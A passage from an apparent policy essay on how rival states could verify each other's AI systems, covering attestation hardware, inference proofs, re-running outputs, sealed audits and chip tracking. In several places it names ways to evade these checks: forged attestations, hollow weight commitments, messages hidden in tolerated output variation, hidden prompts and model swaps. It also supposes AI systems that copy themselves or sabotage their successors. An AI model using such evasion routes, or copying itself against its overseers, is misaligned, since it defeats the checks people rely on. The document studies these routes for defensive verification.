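Suppose B agrees to all this and then considers building a stronger, opaque system in secret. Cankaya uses a simple rule for deterrence. If G is what B would gain by cheating, L is what it would lose if A caught it, and d is the probability that A does, cheating doesn't pay as long as

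d × L > G.

If cheating has a 20% chance of detection, B is deterred only if it would lose more than five times as much from being caught as it would gain from cheating. That gain, G, depends directly on how much readability adds to the cost of training. If both states had to use networks as sparse as those of Gao and colleagues, a state that cheated could build a comparable system with between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computing power, and hardly any penalty would deter it. If readability added 5% to the cost of training, B would gain far less by avoiding it, although B might still want a secret system for other reasons.

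Nobody knows how large G is for readable reasoning. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* lists the efficiency gain from neuralese among the things researchers most need to find out. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that shares an author with the first, describes a coordination problem in which all developers might benefit from keeping their models readable, but each might stop doing so for fear of falling behind. The release of Astra fits that description. OpenAI disclosed the decline in monitorability, attracted a lot of criticism and released the model anyway.

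Leskelä counters that the gains from trade that trust makes possible might outweigh the disadvantages of a more readable design. In the rule above, those gains are part of L, because B would lose them if A caught it cheating. But they deter B only if A can detect cheating. If B can secretly keep an opaque system alongside its readable one, it gets both the gains from trade and the opaque system's extra power.

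Her warning about what a system did before it became readable also affects when the term should start. An opaque system could have left a copy of itself running elsewhere, inserted flaws in software its successor relies on, or written some of its successor's training data. Inspecting the successor's network would not reveal the copy or the flaws. The data would appear in the training record, but someone would have to recognise it. So A and B should adopt the term before their systems have had much freedom to act, and A should ask for a record of what any earlier systems did.

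B also has reason to hesitate because inspectors from A who understood how B's system detects intruders might learn how to get past it. Gao and colleagues used what they learned from a circuit to fool the model, and the same trick worked on ordinary models of similar ability. B would therefore want the inspectors to learn the answer to the agreed question and as little else as possible.

A and B would also need to agree beforehand on what happens when a check fails. Cankaya points out that one can't tell from a mismatched hash whether the cause was cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. The checks will stop deterring B if it can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement won't last long if A treats every mismatch as a violation. Cankaya suggests testing extensively to learn what ordinary errors look like, then investigating mismatches in agreed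 stages that must end in a finding of either error or malice.

Both states could probably accept a term that applied to them equally from the same date, added no more than a few per cent to their costs and kept their secrets from the inspectors. Training records might meet the cost condition within a few years, and readable reasoning might too if neuralese has only a small advantage over it. Fully readable networks are far too expensive now. Each state would also want evidence that the other had no secret opaque system. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes ways to show that a data centre isn't being used for frontier training without revealing what it is used for.

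## Proving that the inspected model is the one in use

Even if A inspects a model and finds nothing wrong with it, A still has to confirm that B handed over the system it really uses, not a harmless substitute. Testing can't confirm this. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), red-team evaluations can't verify that the model a company serves is the version its customers expect.

A can use B's hardware to certify which model is running, demand a mathematical proof that the inspected model produced each output, or rerun the model and compare the outputs. All three methods require B's help. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 50 defences for AI services and found that customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider on their own.

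### One check from start to finish

Attestation relies on protected hardware, which isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that nobody else, including the machine's owner, can read or alter it. A check would go like this:

1. **Hashing.** The inspectors compute a hash, or fingerprint, of the weights they examined. A has to trust the computer that does this, because otherwise B could let A examine one file and hash another.
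2. **Loading.** B starts an agreed program inside the protected hardware, which records a hash of that program. The program hashes the weights and refuses to run them unless the result matches the inspectors' hash. A has to trust this program, but it is ordinary readable code that A can check line by line.
3. **Challenge.** A sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. Without one, B could record a valid answer today and replay it after replacing the model.
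4. **Signing.** The hardware signs the two hashes and the nonce with a secret key. A has to trust that the key has never left the chip and that the chip's designer and manufacturer left no way around the protection.
5. **Comparison.** A checks the signature and the nonce, and compares both hashes with its own records. It relies on the chip maker to say which keys belong to genuine chips. Whoever controls that list could make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one.

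The signed statement is

signature = Sign(program hash, weights hash, nonce).

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) gives the basic version, which covers the program and the nonce. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how to add the weights. A trusts the reported hash of the weights because A trusts the program that computed it. A separate certificate links that hash to a property that auditors have tested, such as a benchmark score. For A and B, the certificate would be the inspection report.

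Parts of this already work. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system whose loader checks the model's weights, configuration and tokenizer (which splits text into word fragments) before letting the model start. Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so A needs a signed report from these as well as from the main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which the GPU releases session keys only after both reports pass verification. A then has to trust two manufacturers, Intel and Nvidia.

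The signature shows what B loaded, but A also wants to know which system produced a particular action. The program could create a second key when it starts, include the public half in the signed statement, and sign every output with the secret half. An output without that signature must have come from somewhere else. A would also repeat the challenge at unpredictable times, in case B has shut the system down and started another.

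### The owner of the machine is the adversary

Companies normally use protected hardware to keep their data from a cloud provider's staff and other customers, and they can choose a chip maker they trust. But if A is the United States and B is China, A would have reason to doubt a signature from a Chinese chip, and B would have reason to fear that an American chip leaks its secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that extensive design disclosures and physical checks of the hardware might deal with this distrust, but these would be slow and expensive.

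B also has physical access to the chips, which are in its own buildings. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes attestation for large models, treats physical attacks such as swapping GPUs as out of scope. In 2025 researchers published two practical physical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both use a device attached to the machine to extract secrets from protected hardware, and that fixing this requires changing the processor. It adds that guarded data centres resist such attacks better because outsiders can't reach the machines. That doesn't help A, because B employs the guards.

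An attacker doesn't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors using only software. With such a secret, B could forge the signature in step 4, and every comparison in step 5 would still succeed. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, cites attacks on protected hardware published in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so A should expect more attacks.

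*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion, and the replacements might have flaws of their own. A and B could instead guard the existing machines together, with seals and cameras that reveal tampering and inspectors who take random chips apart. A would then rely on the inspectors and cameras at least as much as on the signature.

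### Proving each output

A zero-knowledge proof of inference (running a trained model) doesn't depend on trusted chips. B first publishes a commitment, which, like a hash, fixes the weights without revealing them. B then attaches to each output a proof that the committed weights produced it from the given input. A can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

Proving a model's output has become much faster. In November 2025, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues) cited an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights, assuming a separate proof for every token. A year later, Solberg (2026) reported in *Sable* that proving a 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion weights took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents another system, FlashProve,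 and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026) gives FlashProve's overhead in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Solberg compares the two designs.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | About 32 billion weights | About 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion |
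| Overhead compared with running the model | 41–50 times | 70–95 times |
| Size of a proof | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | About 19 MB per request |
| What the proof covers | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops | By default, one token; optionally, a looser check of every token |
| Whether it hides the weights | No; about 20,000 proofs would leak them | Yes |

If the cost grew in proportion to the number of weights, Sable would need about $2 to prove a 4,096-token request to a model with a trillion weights. At a million requests a day, that is $2 million a day, which a state could afford. Long tasks would cost much more, because an AI agent can read and write far more than 4,096 tokens during one. A proof also takes longer than the action it describes. A system that defends a network has to respond at once, so A would receive the proof after the system had acted.

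Both proof systems also replace the model with a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding would make exact proofs impractical. This changes the model slightly. Solberg found that the two versions of one model agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. A small difference in arithmetic might matter if a system has a rare trigger, so A should inspect the whole-number version and B should run it.

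The proof shows that some committed weights produced the output, but these may not be the weights A expects. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a company could commit to weights that fill a large declared design but compute only what a much smaller model would. Every proof would still be valid, because the proofs don't identify the model. A can close this gap by checking during the inspection that B's commitment matches the weights being inspected.

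### Running the outputs again

A could also run the inspected model on B's inputs and check whether the outputs match B's. This takes much less computation than a proof, but, as with repeated training steps, rounding can make the results differ even if B is honest. The sum (a + b) + c can come out slightly different from a + (b + c), and the order of additions depends on the chip and on how many other requests it is handling. Karvonen and colleagues mention an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input produced 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely token.

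Their method tolerates these differences. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and selects the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the same seed can reproduce them. At each position in B's output, A calculates

gap = highest total − total for the token B reported.

If A's calculation selects the same token, the gap is zero. Rounding should cause only occasional, small gaps, while a different model should cause larger and more frequent ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. After 300 tokens, their method could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from a version compressed to four bits per weight.

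B must not choose the seed, or it could try seeds until the model produced the text B wanted. A fixed seed also prevents a simpler fraud, in which B's officers write the output themselves. Some methods that compare fingerprints of the model's activations can miss this fraud because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, a provider can write any text it likes, run the model on it, and submit perfect fingerprints.

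Re-running a request is often three to five times as fast as producing the original output, because A already has the finished text and can process all the tokens at once. Checking every output this way would therefore add roughly 20–33% to the total computation, while proving every output with Sable would multiply it by more than 40. A could check only a sample, but it would need a large one if B needed to cheat just a few times. If B used a substitute model for ten requests in a million, A would have to check about 26% of all requests to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

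The method is worse at detecting small changes. Karvonen and colleagues found that a slight increase in the randomness of the output, one of the smallest changes they tested, was hard to distinguish from honest rounding for one of their models when the provider and the checker used different GPUs. B could also exploit the tolerance by choosing among the tokens A would accept, for example to smuggle a message out in ordinary text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) therefore tries to measure how much variation is honest, so that an inspector can recognise any variation beyond that as suspicious.

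A and B could avoid most of this by agreeing on hardware and software that give identical results every time. *LLM-42* (2026) describes one such system, which generates text at normal speed, recalculates it in a fixed order, and goes back to correct any token that differs. A could then demand an exact match.

However, A can't re-run anything without the model's weights and B's requests to it, and those requests may be state secrets. The two states would therefore need a computer that neither could use to steal from the other. Re-running and proofs also cover only the outputs that B submits. B wouldn't submit outputs from an attack on A's grid, so A would need an independent way to know that B had submitted everything.

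### What the hash leaves out

Even if A knows that the weights in use are exactly the ones it inspected, B can still change what the system does. Zhou and colleagues divide an AI service into five layers, and the weights belong to the first. The fourth layer combines the instructions, retrieved documents, memory and tool results, and the system acts in the fifth.

**Prompts.** B could add a hidden instruction to every request, such as "treat A's power grid as part of the exercise". In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes signed records that link each response to its request, but notes that they don't rule out hidden prompts. An attestation can cover the standing instructions if A and B agree on them in advance. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose published policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software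 that runs it and the system prompt. But B's system also has to read new messages and network traffic, which nobody can approve in advance.

A system that keeps notes from one task to the next will behave differently as the notes accumulate. A could hash the notes too, but they are supposed to change, and A couldn't judge from a new hash whether a change was dangerous. A would have to read the notes. If A banned notes altogether, B's system might be much worse at its job.

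The same weights can do very different things depending on whether they are connected to a text window or have remote access to a power station. The attestation would have to list every tool and connection, and A would have to make sure that B couldn't attach another one outside the protected hardware. B could also have a second program collect the system's harmless-looking answers and act on them.

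If B fine-tunes the system, the hash of its weights changes and the next check fails. But B could instead train an adapter stored in a separate file and leave the main file untouched. The agreed program therefore has to hash everything it loads and refuse anything else.

**Human orders.** B's officers could misuse the system without altering it. They could ask it to find weaknesses in a type of control equipment that both countries use, which is a legitimate defensive task, and then use the results to attack A. They could also lie to it. A system that aims only to defend B might attack A's grid if it received false sensor data showing that A had attacked first. That attack would be consistent with the objective A had correctly verified.

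B will also have honest reasons to replace the model, such as fixing a security flaw. Every new version needs a new inspection, which may take months, so A and B would have to decide what B may run in the meantime. But B could also secretly train a hostile replacement and install it. If A sends a challenge every hour, it might not detect the swap for up to an hour, and an attack on a power grid might be over by then.

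### Systems that B hasn't declared

Baker and colleagues propose accounting for all large-scale computing to rule out a second system. A would have to check the uses that B declares, confirm that those uses make up all the work B's chips did, and confirm that B has no other chips.

Suppose B declares a data centre with 10,000 chips, and A measures the chips' power use to estimate how much computation they did. If A's estimate is accurate only to within 5%, B could divert the equivalent of 500 chips without A noticing. Baker and colleagues accept this kind of imprecision because they are concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for months.

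They describe six layers of verification. Each is a set of methods that could in principle be enough on its own, so the others serve as backup.

| Layer | How it would work | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they run | Basic versions are common, but probably hackable; complete records don't exist yet |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted sample the data passing between chips, and A compares it with the declared work | The devices and the analysis need development; the strongest version needs redesigned network hardware |
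| Analog sensors | Sensors measure power use or heat, and trusted computers re-run parts of the declared work | The sensors, the trusted computers and some of the tests need development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations to inspectors in confidence, perhaps for a reward | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about an agreed list of subjects | Could start with little preparation |
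| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already exists and doesn't need B's consent |

This was the situation in mid-2025. Proofs now take much less computation, but researchers were still working on the technical layers in 2026. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about AI verification, lists protected hardware, zero-knowledge proofs, re-running computations and analog sensors among its subjects. If A and B signed an agreement today, they would rely mostly on people to verify it.

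People who work on large projects are a fairly good source of evidence about them. Google DeepMind named 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, and any of them could reveal a violation. Insiders could also reveal attempts to defeat the technical layers of verification, since secretly altering a chip's design would involve many of the manufacturer's staff. But Baker and colleagues warn that a state could restrict a violation to a small group of vetted and closely watched employees, and that fewer people will be involved as AI systems take over more of the work.

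### Hidden data centres

B could put a data centre underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory, where satellites would struggle to find it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips instead. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each one as it leaves the chip plant and track it until it is destroyed. This would also help if B spread its training over many small sites.

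Existing chips are harder to account for. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. If inspectors lost track of 1% of these, about 40,000 chips would be missing, more than enough for a large secret project.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips could hold it. No plausible inspection would find every such server in a large country. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous uses of a frontier model may not have to be large, and that most of their proposed verification layers would probably miss small ones.

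One partial solution is for B to keep its most capable model encrypted so that only monitored chips can run it. This works only for models that B has protected from the start. B might have copied a model before the agreement, and it can download an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro at any time. So A might be able to rule out a secret system at the frontier, but not a less advanced one that could still do serious harm.

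Compliance-locked chips, a more drastic option, would slow down or stop unless they regularly received permission to continue, so a hidden data centre would soon become useless. The lock would have to survive attacks by a state that owned the chips. Whoever issued the permissions could also switch off another country's AI systems, although Baker and colleagues mention proposals that would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

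### Tying weapons to the attested system

If A can't rule out a hidden system, it could try to ensure that only the inspected one can do harm. Suppose B's missile launchers accepted only commands signed with a particular key, and the protected hardware released that key only to a system with the agreed hashes. A hidden system then couldn't launch the missiles, even if it planned an attack.

The lock would have to be built into the launcher so that B couldn't remove or bypass it without leaving traces. A would also have to know how many launchers B has, since even one launcher without a lock would defeat the scheme. Arms inspectors have counted missiles for decades, which is much easier than searching for individual servers. The same approach could work for armed drones, or for equipment that controls a dam or a power station.

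B would have good reasons to refuse. A faulty chip could leave B unable to defend itself, and A might find a way to jam the lock. B would probably insist that its officers be able to override the system. But then A would again have to rely on those officers' intentions, whatever it had learned about the AI system's objective.

This approach is least useful against the attack that worries A and B most, which is an AI system breaking into a power grid. Such a system needs only an internet connection, which B could get through a rented computer in a third country, so there is no launcher to lock. A could instead protect its own grid by disconnecting the controls from the internet or having them accept only commands signed by A's operators. This would give A some protection against every attacker, and A could do it without inspecting B's system.

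## Proving something about a model without giving it away

B might refuse an inspection even if it has nothing to hide. The access A would need to find a hidden objective would also let A copy B's system, learn how B built it or work out how to defeat it. If B grants less access, A may learn too little to rely on.

| What B provides | What A can check | What else A could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | How the system behaves in situations A invents | Some of the system's abilities, by training a model on the answers |
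| The system's written reasoning | What reasons it gives for its actions | Better training material, because it shows how the system solves problems |
| Training data | What B taught the system | B's sources and methods |
| Weights | What the network computes on any input A tries | The whole system, which A could run, retrain or search for weaknesses |

B can't hand over only the weights that make its system hostile or harmless, because many of the same weights are involved in its skills, and nobody knows how to separate the two. With missiles, a state can show inspectors a missile's length without showing them its guidance software.

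### Copying a model through its answers

Even black-box access can give a lot away. Developers often make smaller versions of their own models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. They can do the same with a competitor's model without seeing its weights.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies used a grey market of proxies to get round regional restrictions, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and collected the models' reasoning as well as their answers. They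 think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress in AI to the country's own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Some of the agencies' details are questionable. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. This discrepancy gives China something to dispute, though it doesn't refute the main accusation.

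B would find it hard to tell a thorough audit from distillation. A needs about three million tests without a failure to bound the model's failure rate below one in a million. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long, A would collect three billion tokens from three million requests, which is roughly the scale the agencies complain about. B could allow fewer queries, but A's bound would then be weaker.

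The agencies also advise US companies that suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly, to make them less useful for training. If B did this to A's inspectors, the inspectors would be testing something other than the system B uses.

### Why states refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the same dilemma is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, A monitors B, which could arm in secret. For an agreement to work, A's monitoring must detect cheating reliably enough to deter B, without revealing so much about B that A would gain by breaking the agreement.

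Suppose everything in dispute is worth 100. A conflict would leave A with 50 and B with 40, and destroy the other 10. A deal therefore saves 10, and A can offer B up to that much as a reward for not arming. Arming costs B 1 and has a 10% chance of success. Success would be worth 40 to B, but A would notice it and withdraw the reward. A would also withdraw the reward if it detected a failed attempt, which it does with probability τ. Ignoring any discount for future payoffs, B compares

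expected loss = 10 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) = 1 + 9τ

with

expected gain = 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3.

B complies if τ is at least 2/9, or about 22%. If A's spies and satellites would detect only 10% of attempts, A needs inspectors as well.

But B can get 40 without admitting any inspectors, so it won't accept a deal that leaves A with more than 60. If what the inspectors learn raises A's payoff for attacking from 50 to 65, A would do better by attacking than by keeping any deal B would accept. B can foresee this, so it refuses the inspection and there is no deal.

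Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This left other countries unsure whether Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, and their uncertainty contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without entering the other's territory.

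Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks have so much influence because neither side will accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other side's hawks.

If Coe and Vaynman are right, an agreement about AI objectives would be especially difficult. A can't observe an objective from a satellite, and spies who stole the weights would have taken what B wants to protect. However, Coe and Vaynman also find that the superpowers did agree to inspections in the rare cases where the inspections revealed little else. A and B would therefore need a way to answer the agreed question while revealing almost nothing more.

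### A device that answers yes or no

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. They can confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead by measuring the radiation it gives off, but a detailed measurement would also reveal how the warhead works. A device called an information barrier is designed to keep those details from the inspectors. It takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light. One criterion might be that the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium.

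Both sides have to trust the device. The host needs to know that it doesn't store or transmit the full measurement, and the inspector needs to know that it isn't rigged to show a green light regardless of what is in the container. One solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices around the end of the 1990s, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together. Neither project led to a treaty that uses one.

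The AI version would be a program that tests the secret weights and releases only an agreed result. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that this has an advantage over human inspectors, who remember what they see, because both states can read the program line by line and confirm that it stores and transmits only what its task requires.

### Running an agreed test on secret weights

*Attestable Audit* describes how this could work. Its design assumes that a malicious developer may present false certificates, and that whoever checks the certificates will try to learn the developer's secrets. A and B would do the following:

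1. They agree on an auditing program, a set of tests and a scoring rule. Both can read the program and calculate its hash.
2. B loads the program and the weights into protected hardware.
3. The program calculates the hash of the weights, runs the tests and produces a verdict.
4. The hardware signs a certificate that ties these together, and nothing else leaves the machine:

   certificate = Sign(program hash, weights hash, test settings, verdict).

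5. A checks the signature and confirms that the program hash is the one it calculated. Whenever B's working system attests which weights it is running, A checks that their hash matches the certificate.

A then knows that the weights B is using received that verdict, even though A has never seen the weights. The certificate can be reused as long as the weights stay the same.

This approach is still mostly at the design stage for large AI models. The prototype in *Attestable Audit* checks short Python scripts with a security scanner, and the version for language models is only a sketch. But Harack describes a demonstration by OpenMined, a nonprofit, with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected a program together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. He thinks the approach could work at scale today for commercial models.

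B could cheat without breaking the hardware by running the audit repeatedly and showing A only the best result. If a bad model had a 5% chance of passing, 60 independent attempts would give it a 95% chance of passing at least once. *Attestable Audit* recommends that whoever relies on the certificates should specify the tests in advance. A could also supply a fresh random number that determines which tests the program runs, so that B couldn't rerun the audit until it drew easy ones.

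If B knows the tests, it can train its system to pass them. A may also want to keep them secret for its own reasons, because a realistic test of whether B's system would attack A's power grid needs a realistic copy of the grid, which B could use to plan an attack. Harack therefore recommends hiding the tests from B as well as the weights from A. Both would go into the protected hardware encrypted, and each state could read only the program that combines them.

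If B can't see A's tests, B can't tell what the answers will reveal. A yes-or-no verdict contains at most one bit of information, and a model with a trillion weights stored at four bits each contains four trillion, so A couldn't copy the model this way. But 20 verdicts are enough to pick out one possibility from a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). If A had a list of a million ways to break into a network, it could use 20 secret tests to find one that B's system fails to notice. B would have to limit how many verdicts A gets, and might also need the right to examine the tests afterwards.

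*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* deals with a similar leak in services that handle users' private data, where even restricted outputs may reveal more than intended. It proposes recording the exact contents, recipient and purpose of every disclosure before it happens. Such a record wouldn't prevent a leak, but B could use it to find out what A had learned.

The hardware remains a weak point. *Attestable Audit* notes that the TEE.fail attack needs equipment costing less than a thousand dollars, so B could forge a certificate if it hosted the audit, and A could steal the weights if A hosted it. The paper recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company. Most of the largest cloud companies are American or Chinese, so the United States and China might not find one they both consider neutral.

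Harack also doubts that current hardware would withstand a determined great power. For the most sensitive systems, he suggests a highly secure data centre that both sides oversee. B would run its system in private on hardware that records cryptographic commitments to the computations. B would later bring the data to the shared data centre, where approved programs would check it against the commitments and run the tests. Nobody has built such a data centre for two rival states, and Harack expects the complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

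### Findings that are hard to filter

A sealed audit works best when A knows exactly what to test for. An information barrier can measure plutonium because physicists know what radiation plutonium emits, but nobody has a comparable signature for a hostile objective. A certificate can show that B's model attacked in none of 10,000 specified tests, but as *Attestable Audit* acknowledges, the value of a verdict depends entirely on the quality of the audit.

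The search for a hidden objective is usually open-ended. In the auditing game, investigators decided what to look for in the training data based on oddities they had already noticed, so nobody could have written the search as a fixed program beforehand.

The findings are also difficult to filter. Suppose A's auditors put B's system into a simulated crisis and it breaks into a substation through a flaw that no one outside B knows about. The transcript would be excellent evidence against the system, but releasing it through the barrier would also teach A how to attack substations, including B's own. If the barrier shows only that the system failed the test, B can call the result a false alarm, and A can't check.

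Alternatively, an AI system could do the searching inside the protected hardware and report only its conclusion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a mutually trusted AI evaluator could verify complex properties this way, if the technology develops favourably. But A and B would both have to trust an evaluator that neither can fully interpret. Its reports would also have to be very short, because an evaluator that A had trained could hide some of B's secrets in the wording of a longer report.

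A and B could also release evidence in stages. A green light would end the audit, while a red light would let a few inspectors from each side read the relevant transcript in a guarded room. An honest B would then lose secrets only after a false alarm, but A would still need permission to run an open-ended search.

### Revealing a secret on a condition

A could also see B's secrets after binding itself not to exploit them. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies this by extending program equilibrium to players with private information. What each player's program reveals and how it acts can depend on what the other players' programs would do.

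In their example, two countries are close to war over some territory. Call them A and B. A doesn't know whether B's army is strong or weak. B also has a weak point in one of two places, and A doesn't know which. Inspectors who assessed the army would find the weak point too. Suppose that:

- the territory is worth 1, and a war costs each country 0.1
- B would win a war 60% of the time if its army is strong and 20% of the time if it is weak
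- A thinks there is a 20% chance that B's army is strong
- a sneak attack on the weak point gains A 0.1 and costs B 0.2, but attacking the wrong place costs A 0.2, so A won't guess.

A strong B can expect 0.5 from a war (0.6 − 0.1), and a weak B can expect 0.1. If A offers B a tenth of the territory, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.9. A strong B fights, which leaves A with 0.3. The low offer gives A 0.78 on average, compared with 0.5 from always offering half the territory. So A makes the low offer, and there is a war whenever B is strong.

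A strong B could prevent the war by letting A's inspectors in. But A would then offer B half the territory and attack the weak point, which would leave B with 0.3. B would rather fight and get 0.5.

Now suppose B's program reveals everything, but only to a program that will offer B 0.6 if B is strong and never attack the weak point. If A submits such a program, a strong B gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, and A gets 0.4 instead of 0.3. If A submits a program that would exploit the information, B's program reveals nothing and A is no better off. Both countries therefore gain from the conditional promise, although B would have refused to reveal the information unconditionally.

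DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that programs like these can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. The others can withhold their secrets from a player they are punishing. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt Oesterheld's simulation scheme to keep the programs from waiting for each other forever.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that B can refuse to reveal its army's strength but can't fake it, that both countries start from the same probabilities, and that their programs bind them completely. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current systems lack these abilities, and present their results as an upper limit on cooperation.

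The binding promise is the hardest part for A and B. A's officers can't forget B's weak point once they have seen it, and nothing forces A to keep a written promise. If A's AI system made the promise, B would have to verify that an opaque neural network would keep it, which is A's original problem in reverse. A short auditing program can serve as a promise that B can check, because B can read the code before unlocking the weights. So protected hardware offers a limited form of conditional revelation today, as long as the hardware is secure and a readable program can answer A's question.

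### What developers already let outsiders see

The simplest existing arrangement is to publish the weights. A can study DeepSeek V4 Pro for as long as it likes, retrain it and keep the findings to itself. But developers of open-weight models usually keep their training data private, and they can't take the weights back. A state is also unlikely to publish the system that defends its military networks.

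Some companies instead let a few outsiders see a great deal and control what they publish. In October 2026, Anthropic gave evaluators from the nonprofit METR much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the evaluators are meant to examine the private evidence and publish their conclusions.

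The METR team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices and use its internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. METR may disclose when Anthropic has used this right and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

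METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

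Despite redaction, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

Companies had more control over an earlier exercise. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

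OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, its *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists outside assessments of subjects including scheming, deception and offensive hacking. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

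Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

B couldn't simply give A's inspectors the same access. METR's staff don't work for a competing developer, and they risk losing their access if they leak Anthropic's secrets. A's inspectors would work for the state that B most wants to keep its secrets from. A neutral inspectorate would be safer for B, but A would have to act on its conclusions and might never see the best evidence for them. A treaty could at least let the inspectors disclose, as METR can, that B had withheld evidence and whether their conclusions depended on it.

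## Verifying narrow promises in place of whole objectives

If A can't confirm what B's system is trying to do, it could ask B for a narrow commitment, which is a promise about one behaviour or limit that is easier to check. For example, B could promise that its system has no connection to any machine outside B's own networks. A still wouldn't know the system's objective, but as long as B keeps the promise, even a hostile system can't send commands to A's grid over the internet.

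Arms control has often relied on narrow promises. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union capped their underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and neither had to persuade the other that it would never use its bombs.

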